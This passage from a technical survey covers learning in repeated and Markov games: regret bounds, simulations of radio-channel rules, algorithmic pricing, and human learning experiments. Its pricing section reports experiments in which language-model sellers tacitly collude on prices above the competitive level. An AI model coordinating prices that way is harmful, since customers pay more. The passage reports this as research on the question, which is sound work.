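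The target is also modest in cooperative games. In the channel game, a radio can guarantee only 1/2 per round by choosing channels at random. A radio that reaches its minimax value may therefore lose half its messages even when its partner would have used the other channel. *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* (2023) describes the aim as learning a defensive strategy, with no need to exploit an opponent's weakness. Against a weak opponent, this kind of regret can be negative.

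The learner must still see the state. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) considers players who receive only partial signals about the state. If the opponent's signals and actions are hidden, even regret against the minimax value can be exponential. This is true even if the opponent uses one fixed policy, and the learner knows that policy and everything else about the game except the probabilities that link states to signals.

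### How Tian's learner updates

The learner of Tian and colleagues keeps an estimate V(s) of the future payoff from each state s, along with an average loss for each action in that state. Each time it visits s, it goes through these steps:

1. Draw an action from the current probabilities for s, and observe the payoff r and the next state s′.
2. Move V(s) by a fraction α towards r + V(s′) + β. The bonus β shrinks as visits to s accumulate, and it keeps the estimates optimistic.
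3. Calculate the loss H − r − V(s′) for the action played and divide it by the action's probability plus a small constant. Every other action gets a loss of 0 for this visit.
4. Move each action's average loss by the fraction α towards its new loss.
5. Give each action a new probability proportional to exp(−η × its average loss/α), where η is a small number that shrinks with the visits.

Suppose an episode has two steps, r is 1, V(s′) is 0.5, β is 0.1 and α is 0.25. If the estimate for s is 1.2, it moves a quarter of the way towards 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, to 1.3. The loss for the action played, before the division, is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

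The learner does not need to see the opponent's actions because it stores values of states. If it stored a value for each combination of a state and both players' actions, it would have to see what the opponent did. It would also need far more data when it has many opponents, whereas the regret bound of Tian and colleagues does not depend on how many joint actions the opponents have.

The fraction α determines how quickly the learner forgets. On the t-th visit it equals (GH + 1)/(GH + t), where G is a number that the designer chooses. On the tenth visit with H = 2, α is 0.25 for G = 1, the self-play setting, and 0.55 for G = 5. Apart from logarithms and smaller terms, the regret is at most of the order of

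√(GH⁵SAK) + KH/G

where S is now the largest number of states at any one step, and A is the number of the learner's own actions. With a large G, each estimate rests on fewer visits and is noisier, which raises the first term. With a small G, the estimates lag behind an opponent who changes, which raises the second. For G = 1 the second term is KH, as much as the learner could lose in total. Setting G in proportion to K^(1/3) balances the terms and gives regret of order K^(2/3).

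Against weak opponents, the learner does better than the theorem guarantees. The proof bounds the difference between the learner's optimistic estimates and the payoffs it earns. If the opponent keeps making mistakes, the estimates stay above V\*, so the payoffs rise above V\* too.

### Empirical Nash-value regret

The K^(2/3) guarantee is unsatisfying when the opponent never changes its policy, because the learner then faces a single-player problem, where other methods achieve regret of order √K against the best policy in hindsight. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a target that depends on what the opponent did.

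They calculate the value of a restricted game, working back from the last step. In each state, the opponent may use only the strategies it used there in at least one of the K episodes. The result is the *empirical Nash value*, which lies between the minimax value and the average payoff of the best policy in hindsight. Matching pennies, a game with a single state, shows the difference. The learner is the matcher.

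| Opponent's probability of heads | Minimax value | Empirical Nash value | Best fixed action in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 in every round | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 in half the rounds, 0.6 in the other half | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 in 90% of rounds, 0.3 in 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

If the opponent never changes, the new target equals the best policy in hindsight. In the last row it falls to the minimax value, and would do so even if the opponent had used 0.3 in only one round out of a million. An opponent can therefore make the target easy with a single unusual episode.

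Liu, Luo and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against this target over K episodes is at most on the order of the smaller of √K + (CK)^(1/3) and √(LK). C measures how much the opponent's policies vary, and L counts how often the opponent switches policy. The algorithm does not need to know C or L. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 1,000 for a fixed opponent, 2,000 for one that switches four times, and K^(2/3), or 10,000, in the worst case.

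### A bound of order √K, at a price

In November 2026, the same researchers, Liu, Luo and colleagues, proved regret of order √K against the empirical Nash value for any opponent, including one who adapts to the learner (*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*).

They first explain why the earlier approach gets stuck. Suppose a game has two steps and is played for a million episodes, and the learner always reaches the same state at the second step. The opponent makes the loss in this state 0 for the first 990,000 episodes and 1 for the last 10,000. If the learner averages the loss over all its visits, its estimate never exceeds 0.01. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the estimated losses used to update the first step therefore total about 50, while the true losses total 10,000.

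Forgetting old visits reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. If the learner uses only about the last W visits, the lag contributes up to W to the regret, and relearning the same decisions contributes about K/√W. These amounts are equal when W is K^(2/3). In the example, W and both amounts are then 10,000. Liu, Luo and colleagues prove that their earlier algorithm, with any fixed rate of forgetting, has regret of at least order K^(2/3) in some games.

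The new algorithm keeps a large collection of candidate tables instead of one estimate per state. Each table predicts the future loss from every state and has its own strategy for every state. The learner checks whether each table's predictions are consistent. For example, suppose a table predicts a loss of 0.2 from one state. If the learner loses 0.1 there and moves to a state from which the table predicts 0.3, the first prediction was 0.2 too low, and the learner gives the table less weight.

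In each state, the learner mixes the tables' strategies in proportions chosen for that state. Relying on the tables with the lowest predictions would keep actual losses from exceeding predicted ones, however the opponent moves the game between states. But some of those tables may have very little overall weight, and using them heavily makes the updates noisy. The algorithm chooses proportions that limit both the excess loss and the noise. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 to help develop the algorithm and its proof.

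Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most on the order of H^(3/2)S√(AK), where S now counts the states across all steps. No algorithm can improve the dependence on K and A. But the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of states. A game with two steps, three states at the second step and 1,000 episodes has about a billion tables. Liu, Luo and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach the same bound.

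### Seeing the opponent's actions or its whole policy

The lock game becomes easy to learn once the learner sees the opponent's actions, but other games stay hard. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that regret against the best policy in hindsight can still be exponential.

An opponent that remembers the learner's actions can make learning very slow. Suppose each episode lasts 20 steps with two actions per step, and the opponent concedes a point at the end only if the learner's actions match a secret list. The learner sees everything the opponent does, but the opponent's earlier moves reveal nothing about the list, so the learner has to search about a million possible lists. More generally, Liu, Wang and Jin show that an opponent who remembers the episode can imitate any environment with a hidden state, and learning in such environments can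 take exponentially long.

Regret can also be exponential when the opponent has no memory within the episode and draws one of H Markov policies at random before each episode. The learner sees the resulting actions but not which policy produced them.

The problem becomes manageable if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode. In the example with the secret list, the learner would know the list after one episode. The algorithm of Liu, Wang and Jin estimates how the game moves between states and uses this estimate to calculate how well each policy in a comparison class would have done against the revealed policy. It then raises the weights of the better policies, as EXP3 does for actions. Its regret against the best Markov policy in hindsight is of order √K, even if the opponent uses general policies.

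Learning can still be hard when the opponent's policies are revealed. Suppose the learner wins only if its last action matches the opponent's, and the opponent draws a fresh random sequence of 20 actions for each episode. Any learner wins half the time. A general policy chosen in hindsight can do much better, because the opponent's first 19 actions usually identify the episode and therefore the last action. Regret against such policies is exponential, although no learner could have predicted the draws. Liu, Wang and Jin also prove that, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no computationally efficient algorithm can always match the best Markov policy, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent draws from a small, known set of policies.

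These results seem to contradict the November 2026 paper, whose introduction remarks that guarantees of sublinear external regret are well established when the learner sees the opponent's actions. External regret usually means regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, but the results the paper cites measure regret against the minimax value. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) bounds regret "compared to the game value". *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares the learner with what it could earn against an opponent who best-responds, which is also the minimax value. The remark is therefore correct for the minimax value but not for external regret.

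| What the learner sees besides states and its own payoffs | Regret against the minimax value | Regret against the best Markov policy in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | √K, or K^(2/3) with an efficient algorithm | Linear in K or exponential in H |
| The opponent's actions | √K | Linear in K or exponential in H |
| The opponent's whole policy after each episode | √K | √K, but no efficient algorithm in general |

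The entries for the best policy in hindsight describe the worst case over all opponents. If the opponent sticks to one Markov policy, the learner's regret against the best policy can be kept to order √K without seeing any of the opponent's actions.

Like regret in a repeated game, all these measures hold the opponent's choices fixed. *Policy regret* also accounts for how the opponent would have reacted if the learner had played differently. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) notes that no learner can keep policy regret sublinear against an opponent with unlimited memory, so it considers only opponents with bounded memory. The punishing version of fictitious play has unlimited memory, because it punishes a deviation forever.

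### Rare worst cases and large constants

A lower bound proves that a bad opponent exists, but not that a learner is likely to meet one. The opponent in the lock game chooses a new random path in every episode and fits its actions to a secret list that the learner must guess. Few real agents would do this by accident. TDMA radios and simple ALOHA radios, for instance, each follow a single Markov policy if the state includes the position in the TDMA schedule, so the learner can match the best response at the √K rate. Radios that learn or react fall between these cases, and the theorems do not measure how close they are to the worst case.

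Upper bounds can mislead in the other direction, because the rate in K leaves out the other factors. In a game with ten steps, ten states at each step, four actions for the learner and payoffs between 0 and 1 per step, the learner can lose at most 10 per episode. For this game, the table below gives the number of episodes after which each bound guarantees a given average regret, ignoring constants and logarithms.

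| Average regret per episode | Efficient algorithm of Tian and colleagues, K^(2/3) | Algorithm with billions of tables or more, √K |
|---|---|---|
| 10, which guarantees nothing | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 | 40 million | 40 million |
| 0.1 | 40 billion | 4 billion |

The √K bound is better only after 40 million episodes, or about 11 hours at 1,000 episodes per second. This game's collection of tables would be far too large to store, so a designer would have to use the slower rule anyway. That rule's actual regret may be well below its bound, because the proof allows for the worst error at every step.

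## Simulations that compare the rules

A simulation measures what happens in one chosen game, so it can show how far ordinary play stays from the worst case that a proven bound has to cover under its assumptions. It can also test combinations of rules that no theorem covers.

### Six rules on two radio channels

Rose and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They simulated two transmitters, each choosing among two or four frequency bands. Each transmitter's payoff is its spectral efficiency, the data rate it achieves per unit of bandwidth. The payoff drops when the other transmitter is on the same band, and it also depends on how well the band carries the transmitter's signal, which is fixed during a run. Both transmitters used the same rule, and each rule ran for 40 iterations.

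Four of the six rules are fictitious play, its smooth version, regret matching with one regret total per action, and a rule that directly reinforces actions that gave high payoffs. The fifth, best response, is fictitious play with a memory of one round, so each transmitter picks the band that would have been best against the other's last choice. The sixth, JUSTE-RL, uses only payoffs, much like individual Q-learning. It estimates each band's payoff and sets its probabilities from the estimates.

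| Rule | What a transmitter learns each round | Needs a formula for its payoff | Must stay synchronized | Where play is if it settles | Result with two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | The other's action | Yes | Yes | Nash equilibrium | Worst of the six |
| Fictitious play | The other's action | Yes | Yes | Nash equilibrium | Close to the best equilibrium |
| Smooth fictitious play | The other's action | Yes | Yes | Approximate Nash equilibrium | Close to the best equilibrium |
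| Regret matching | The other's action | Yes | Yes | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Close to the best equilibrium |
| Direct reinforcement | Its own payoff | No | No | No particular equilibrium | Lower |
| JUSTE-RL | Its own payoff | No | No | Approximate Nash equilibrium | Lower |

The best equilibrium here is the one with the highest total data rate. Rose and colleagues tracked the data rate from iteration to iteration, and regret matching did best. Fictitious play also did well, although two identical radios that use it can collide forever. The two transmitters probably avoided this because the bands carried one transmitter's signal differently from the other's, so their payoffs differed and they did not switch in unison. This fits Fudenberg and Kreps's remark that the collisions disappear for almost all payoffs.

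Best response did worse than direct reinforcement, even though it had the same information as fictitious play. Rose and colleagues attribute this to a "ping-pong" effect, in which both transmitters, if they prefer the same band, collide there, leave together and return together.

A small calculation shows why extra bands help. Suppose two transmitters each start on their favourite band, rank the bands at random, and always prefer a free band to a shared one. With two bands, they have the same favourite half the time, and then they collide in every iteration. With four bands, they share a favourite only a quarter of the time. After a collision, both move to their second choices, see that the favourite is free, and return to it together. They then collide in every other iteration, or in every iteration if their second choices also coincide. On average, they collide in 1/2 of iterations with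 two bands, 1/6 with four and 1/18 with ten. In the simulations, best response also improved with four bands and became very efficient with many.

JUSTE-RL got worse as bands were added, because it keeps trying every band to improve its estimates. If it tried each inferior band in 2% of iterations, it would spend 2% of its time on inferior bands when there were two bands in total and 18% when there were ten. Direct reinforcement settled quickly in the run that Rose and colleagues plot, but at a point that has a low data rate and matches no equilibrium.

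This early test has only two transmitters and unchanging channels, and it never pairs different rules. It also leaves out EXP3 and the payoff-only version of regret matching, though both existed by 2001. The 40 iterations favour rules that use observed actions, because a payoff-only learner needs many rounds to collect samples.

### More rounds and noisy payoffs

Chapman and colleagues gave learners that see only their own payoffs more time, in a game with three players and two actions each. The game has two pure Nash equilibria. All three players earn 5 in the better one and 2 in the other. Outside these equilibria, one player earns 1 and the others earn nothing. The players do not know these payoffs in advance. The simulation also adds random positive or negative noise, with a maximum size between 5 and 10 in each scenario, so a player can earn less than zero in a round even at the better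 equilibrium.

Chapman and colleagues ran each method 2,500 times for 800 rounds. Some learners saw everyone's actions, kept a payoff estimate for each of the eight combinations of actions, and applied a learning rule to those estimates. Independent learners ignored the other players and kept one estimate for each of their own two actions.

Regret matching with estimated payoffs was at one of the two equilibria in 83% of runs at round 800, and the figure would have been 90% without deliberate exploration. Two rules that react only to the last few rounds were at an equilibrium in 83% and 86% of runs. Fictitious play did almost as well, but it found the better equilibrium in only 76% of runs, compared with more than 80% for each of the other three rules.

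The independent learners needed about 10,000 rounds to reach 97%, more than ten times as long as the learners who saw actions. Their success also depended heavily on how they explored. When a softmax rule cooled from a temperature of 16 to less than 0.001 within 100 rounds, fewer than 60% of their runs reached an equilibrium, and the share never improved. Fictitious players who saw all actions reached about 92% with the same cooling schedule, so seeing actions also made the learners less sensitive to a bad choice of settings.

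### Learners with unequal access to actions

Both comparisons gave every player in a run the same rule. Arslantas and colleagues simulated the mixtures that their convergence theorem covers, in a zero-sum game with two states and two actions per player. They ran each of three pairings 30 times:

- A player who saw every action met one who saw only its own payoffs.
- A player who saw every action met one who saw the opponent's action half the time.
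- Two players who saw every action used different step sizes.

In all three pairings, the players' estimates of each state's value ended within the theorem's error bound. Learning was faster when the less informed player saw half the actions than when it saw none.

The test stays well inside the theorem's conditions, so it gives little evidence about what happens beyond them. The discount factor was 0.3, so a payoff three rounds ahead counts for less than 3% of an immediate one, and the two players' step sizes differed by only about 8%. A simulation with a discount factor of 0.9, or with one player learning ten times as fast, would have been more informative, because the theorem does not establish whether those players converge.

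Donmez and Sayin varied access more finely in their networks of four agents. In each of 50 trials, they decided at random which agents could see each other, with a probability of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for each link, and let the agents play a million rounds. The agents learned faster when they could see more neighbours.

The effect of missing information also depended on the game. When all agents could see each other's actions, play converged at similar rates in zero-sum and potential games. With partial or no access, it converged more slowly in potential games. Donmez and Sayin connect this to exploration, because the equilibria of their zero-sum games involve more mixing. In a potential game, agents often settle on one action and rarely try the others. With their β = 0.25, an agent choosing between two actions whose estimates differ by 1 tries the worse one about once in 56 rounds. An agent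 that sees the others' actions updates both estimates every round, whichever action it plays.

### Sellers that learn their prices

Learners that play a pricing game well can make everyone else worse off. Economists have simulated many markets in which two sellers let algorithms set their prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a market with whole-number prices from 0 to 6 and no production costs. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, and their number is 6 minus the lower price. If the prices are equal, the sellers share the customers.

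If both sellers charge 3, they earn 4.5 each, the most they can earn together. But a seller who undercuts to 2 earns 8 in that round. If both charge 1, each earns 2.5 and neither can gain by changing its price alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement.

Most of these simulations use Q-learners that, unlike the individual Q-learners in the convergence proofs, set prices based on the rival's last price and count future profits as well as current ones. A seller can therefore learn to answer a price cut with its own, which makes undercutting less attractive.

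The less likely sellers are to notice a rival's undercutting, the more patient they must be for this threat to work. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses sellers who hold a high price until they notice a deviation and then charge the competitive price forever. With the numbers above, undercutting from 3 to 2 gains 3.5 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so it does not pay if the discount factor is at least 3.5/(3.5 + 2) = 0.64. If the rival notices an undercut only half the time, the threshold rises to 3.5/(3.5 + 1) = 0.78, and if the rival never notices, undercutting pays however patient the seller is.

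Simulations differ in how often two copies of the same algorithm reach high prices. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that Q-learners with a simple table of estimates tend towards the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, while two methods that use neural networks stay close to the Nash price. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that sellers with neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learners in some runs. The outcome evidently depends heavily on the details of the algorithm and the market, even when all sellers use the same algorithm.

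### A million pairs of differently tuned sellers

Carissimo and colleagues gave every seller the same algorithm but varied its settings. They tried ten values each for the learning rate, the rate of random exploration and the discount factor, which makes 1,000 versions of the seller. They simulated all one million pairs for 40,000 rounds, 40 times each, and recorded the average profits.

They used these profits to analyse a second game, in which each designer chooses settings for its own seller. This game has one equilibrium, in which both designers choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. The resulting prices jump around, and profits are only slightly above the competitive level. A discount factor of 0.22 is far too low for the threat described above, which needs 0.64 to hold a price of 3 and 0.4 to hold a price of 2.

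Carissimo and colleagues conclude that the steady high prices in earlier simulations required designers to coordinate their settings, and that regulators should treat such coordination as explicit collusion. Their argument depends on counting profits from the first round onward. Many earlier simulations looked only at prices after learning had ended, which left out the profits sellers lost through random exploration. The argument also assumes that each designer chooses the best reply to the other's settings, which real designers usually do not know.

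Mixing settings does not always lower profits, however. In the pairs with the highest joint profits, the two sellers always had different settings. One seller typically learned fast, explored often and valued the future, while the other learned slowly, explored little and earned more. In some of these pairs, one seller had simply learned to exploit the other's random prices.

### Sellers that change prices at different times

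*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) varies how often two Q-learning sellers change their prices at the same time, from never to always. The more synchronized the sellers were, the more they colluded.

The market with prices from 0 to 6 shows how this can happen even if the sellers have no memory of each other's prices. Suppose both sellers use only 3 and 1 and always switch together. Each seller earns 4.5 at 3 and 2.5 at 1, so 3 looks better. Neither learns that charging 1 while the other charges 3 earns 5. If the sellers switch at different times, they soon discover this, and their estimate for the high price falls. Switching together, which keeps the two radios colliding, keeps prices high here.

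Different timing does not always reduce collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023), cited by Carissimo and colleagues, found that prices can rise when one seller adjusts its price more often than another. A seller who can respond quickly leaves its rival little to gain from undercutting. This agrees with the asynchronous simulations, in which collusion was more likely when sellers could detect and react to each other's current prices.

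### Language models as sellers

Keppo and colleagues replaced one or both learning algorithms with a 32-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1. The model's parameters stay fixed during the game. Each round's prompt contains up to 100 rounds of past prices, sales and profits, the model's previous plan, and a discount factor. It contains no information about how demand depends on prices.

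This setup allows feedback to be varied. A fully informed seller sees the rival's past prices, while a less informed one sees only its own prices, sales and profits. Keppo and colleagues ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. They stopped a run early if the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.92.

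| Pairing | Final price | Above the competitive price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient language models that see each other's prices | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| The same, but one does not see the rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One patient language model and one that ignores the future | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Patient language models with 32 and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
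| A language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | Not within 1,000 |
| A language model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | Not within 1,000 |

Hiding the rival's prices from one seller removed about two thirds of the increase, as the calculation about unnoticed undercutting would suggest. Less information made the sellers worse off, as it did the players in the radio simulations, but the sellers' customers gained.

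High prices mostly did not last when the sellers ran different kinds of algorithm. Keppo and colleagues suggest that a Q-learner cannot interpret the cooperative price patterns that a language model tries to establish, but they stress that their experiments do not identify the mechanism. When the sellers ran different sizes of the same kind of model, the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Prices then ended almost as high as with two equal models, but took more than twice as long to settle.

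Ten runs per pairing are enough to distinguish 22% from 7%, because prices varied little between runs, but they do not show how other language models would behave. Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and found the same overall pattern, but both models are from 2025. Prices also depended on the number of sellers. Three identical language models ended 36% above the two-seller competitive price, four ended 11% above it, and five ended 3% above it.

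### Agents trained apart

The Q-learner that had stopped learning faced a rival it had not trained with, as do sellers matched from separate training runs of the same algorithm. Carissimo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eschenbaum and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of Q-learners with the same settings until the pairs colluded, then matched sellers from different pairs. Prices had been steady and high, but they became more competitive after the switch. The collusion had depended partly on the particular partner each seller trained with.

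Cooperative agents lose in the same way, as the separately trained cooks in Overcooked V2 did. The size of the loss depends on how much the partners have to agree on. Suppose each pair of radios trained together settles on two different channels at random. Two radios from different pairs then collide half the time if there are two channels, but only a tenth of the time if there are ten. The cooks have to agree on a long series of choices. If a dish required three independent two-way choices to match, cooks trained separately would get it right only one time in eight.

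Chapman and colleagues' players kept reacting to each other during play, as did the language-model sellers. Agents that no longer adapt depend entirely on what they learned from earlier partners. Carissimo and colleagues object for a related reason to letting sellers explore for free before deployment, since the sellers learn to play against rivals they will never meet.

### Agreements and conflicts with the proofs

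Like the proofs, the simulations show that agents learn faster when they see each other's actions, including in potential games, for which the proofs about mixed access give no rates. The simulations are also consistent with the theory of regret. A seller who keeps charging 3 while its rival does the same has a regret of 3.5 per round, because a fixed price of 2 would have earned 8. A seller that uses regret matching or EXP3 could not keep doing this. The Q-learners that collude in simulations either take into account the rival's future reactions, which regret ignores, or fail to discover that undercutting is more profitable.

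*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves some of the simulated results. For any number of sellers and any finite list of prices, it gives conditions under which Q-learners with limited experimentation keep their prices above the competitive level, and a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge. It also distinguishes genuine collusion, in which sellers reward high prices and punish low ones, from spurious collusion, in which they have not learned that undercutting is profitable. Because the final price can be the same in both cases, a researcher has to force one seller to cut its price and observe whether the other retaliates. The distinction matters for a designer who adds exploration, because a seller that tries more prices will learn that undercutting is profitable. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learners that explore enough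 do not collude.

Simulations can also suggest a general rule that is false. Early experiments with fictitious play seemed to support Karlin's conjecture, but some carefully constructed games refute it. Researchers who draw payoffs at random, as Donmez and Sayin did, are unlikely to come across one of these games.

A simulation with a limited number of rounds can also mistake a cycle for a stable outcome. In Shapley's game, players using fictitious play stay on each pair of actions for longer and longer stretches, so a test that calls play settled after 100 steady rounds, like the one for the language models, would eventually stop in the middle of the cycle. Allowing more rounds does not prevent this mistake if the required stretch stays the same.

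For pricing, the largest uncertainty is which algorithms firms use. Most of the simulations use Q-learning, but the survey finds little evidence that it is important or widespread in practice. Carissimo and colleagues also describe not knowing which algorithms firms use as their greatest limitation. Market data provide one check on the simulated mixtures. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, who found that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

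## Laboratory experiments with people

Researchers choose the players' learning rules in a simulation, but in an experiment with people they have to infer the rules from the choices. Nobody trains the subjects together, so each brings their own way of learning. The experimenter can also hide or show an opponent's actions without changing the game, then check which learning rule best fits the choices.

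### Hiding the opponent's coin

Mookherjee and Sopher (1994), in *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, had two groups of ten pairs play matching pennies repeatedly. Only one group saw their opponents' past choices and payoffs. In the other group, players' earlier results with heads and tails influenced what they chose next, as payoff reinforcement predicts. The informed players' choices were considerably closer to independent draws with fixed probabilities, which is how players choose in equilibrium.

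The informed players do not seem to have used fictitious play, which would have produced long runs of the same side. Smooth fictitious play is harder to rule out, because it amounts to tossing an almost fair coin once both players' frequencies are near 1/2.

In larger games, people who saw their opponent's actions seemed to make little use of them. In *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (Mookherjee and Sopher, 1997), 80 economics students in Delhi each played one of four win-or-lose games, with four or six actions, against the same anonymous opponent for 40 rounds. They saw the opponent's choice after every round, kept a written record of past play and had three to five minutes between rounds to think. The stakes were high, since average earnings of 150 rupees were a quarter of a month's room and board.

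These conditions suit fictitious play, but the students' choices departed substantially from equilibrium, and payoff learning explained them better. With one exception across games and player roles, the best-fitting rule weighted each action by the average payoff it had earned when the student played it. Rules based on how often the opponent had played each action fit less well, and their estimates contradicted the rules' assumptions. Mookherjee and Sopher found no clear pattern in how the estimated rule changed with the number of actions or the stakes, which gives no clear support to the idea that people simplify when the payoff table grows.

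### Forecasts from payoffs alone

Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, collected every experiment they could find in which people played a game whose only equilibrium is mixed for at least 100 rounds, and added a new one. They tested their reinforcement rule, under which players choose each action with probability proportional to its payoff total. In the simplest version, one parameter sets the size of the starting totals and therefore how fast players learn. If two actions start at 5 each, a payoff of 1 raises the chosen action's probability from 0.5 to 0.545. If they start at 50 each, it rises only to 0.505.

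Erev and Roth estimated this number from the other experiments before simulating each one, so they tested the rule on choices it had not been fitted to. It predicted those choices better than equilibrium did. Forecasts improved further when the rule let players forget old payoffs and experiment, but *Predicting How People Play Games* also reports improvement from a randomised form of fictitious play. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against using equilibrium to forecast the first few hundred rounds, but weak evidence for payoff learning over belief learning.

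### A game disguised as a box

Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in a black box*, put people under payoff-only feedback without telling them that they were in a game. In each round, a subject received 40 coins and could put any number of them into a "black box", which returned some coins according to a function with a random component. In fact, the computer placed the subjects in new random groups of four each round, multiplied each group's total by e and split the result equally. A subject who put in c coins therefore earned

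40 − c + (e/4) × the group's total

In some phases e was 1.6, so subjects got back 0.4 for each coin they put in, and the best choice was to put in nothing. In others e was 6.4, so they got back 1.6 for each coin, and the best choice was to put in all 40. The 236 subjects made 18,880 decisions, half of them without information about the game or the other players. The figures below come from the eight sessions that began with the black box.

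| | After the payoff fell | After it rose or stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Subject repeated the last contribution | 23% | 33% |
| Average size of a change | 11.4 coins | 9.2 coins |
| Subject went back to the old contribution after trying a new one | 21% | 8% |

Subjects whose payoff fell changed their contributions more often and by larger amounts, and were more likely to undo their last change. Foster and Young's regret testing uses a similar distinction, in which satisfied players keep their strategy and dissatisfied players search. The distinction was less sharp among the subjects. Two contributions picked at random differ by about 14 coins on average, so even subjects whose payoff had not fallen were often searching widely.

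When e was 1.6, contributions drifted towards zero. When e was 6.4, some subjects learned to contribute everything and others never did. Nax and colleagues suggest that variable payoffs may have slowed learning, and the payoff formula supports this. A subject who adds one coin loses 0.6 in the first case and gains 0.6 in the second, so the effect to be learned is equally large. But each coin that someone else adds changes the subject's payoff by 0.4 when e is 1.6 and by 1.6 when e is 6.4, so other players' changes disturb the payoff four times as much at the higher value.

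The same search patterns mostly persisted when subjects knew the rules and saw others' contributions. As in Delhi, some subjects who could have used more information kept acting on their own payoffs.

### How much the past counts

Belief learners can also differ in how quickly they forget. Cheung and Friedman, in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, fitted a belief-learning model to each player separately. In the model, an action seen k rounds before the latest round has weight γᵏ, where γ is the player's memory parameter. At γ = 1 all rounds count equally, as in fictitious play, and at γ = 0 only the latest round counts, as in the best-response rule that Rose and colleagues simulated.

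Suppose a matcher has seen seven heads followed by three tails. With γ = 1, the matcher expects heads 70% of the time and shows heads. With γ = 0.9, the estimate is 58%, and the matcher still shows heads. With γ = 0.5, the estimate falls to 12%, and the matcher shows tails.

Cheung and Friedman found players of both extreme types and players in between. A model with one γ for all players fit significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions. For example, if half the players have γ = 1 and half have γ = 0, a single intermediate estimate describes none of them.

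### Experience-weighted attraction

The experiments seem to divide people into payoff learners and belief learners, but a person could be partly both. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, proposed a model that contains both kinds of learning as special cases. Each action has an attraction A(a), and the player also carries an experience weight N. After round t, in which the opponent plays bₜ, the player updates both:

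N(t) = ρN(t−1) + 1

A(a) ← [φN(t−1)A(a) + w(a)u₁(a, bₜ)] / N(t)

The weight w(a) is 1 for the action played and δ for every other action, so δ is the weight on payoffs the player could have received but did not. The parameter φ sets how much of the old attractions carries over, and ρ sets how fast experience accumulates. The player chooses an action with softmax probabilities based on the attractions.

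If δ and ρ are both 0, each attraction is a running total of the payoffs the action has actually earned, which is reinforcement learning. If δ is 1 and ρ equals φ, each attraction is the expected payoff against the opponent's past actions, weighted as in Cheung and Friedman's model with γ = φ. Suppose a player in the channel game starts with N = 1 and an attraction of 0.5 for each channel, picks channel 1 and collides. With φ = 1, the update is as follows.

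| Rule | δ | ρ | New attraction of channel 1 | New attraction of channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fictitious play with softmax choice | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The collision changes nothing under reinforcement learning because the payoff was 0. The other two rules also count the success that channel 2 would have brought.

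Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of three experimental data sets and used them to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so people gave the payoff from an action they had not chosen about half the weight of a payoff they received. Estimates of φ were between about 0.8 and 1, and ρ ranged from 0 to φ. The tests generally rejected both special cases, reinforcement learning and belief learning, though belief models did better in some constant-sum games. The working paper, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), adds that reinforcement models often fit the estimation data better than belief models but predicted new data less well. A good fit to one experiment is therefore weak evidence that people use a given learning rule.

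None of these studies fitted regret matching, but a third setting of the model comes close to it. If δ and φ are 1 and ρ is 0, each attraction is the total that the action would have earned, which differs from its regret only by an amount common to all actions. If only δ changes, to 0.5, this no longer holds, because missed payoffs count half. Suppose channel 1 always pays 0.6 and channel 2 always pays 1. A player who stays on channel 1 adds 0.6 to the attraction of channel 1 each round and only 0.5 to that of channel 2. The player can therefore settle on the worse channel for good, with a regret of 0.4 per round.

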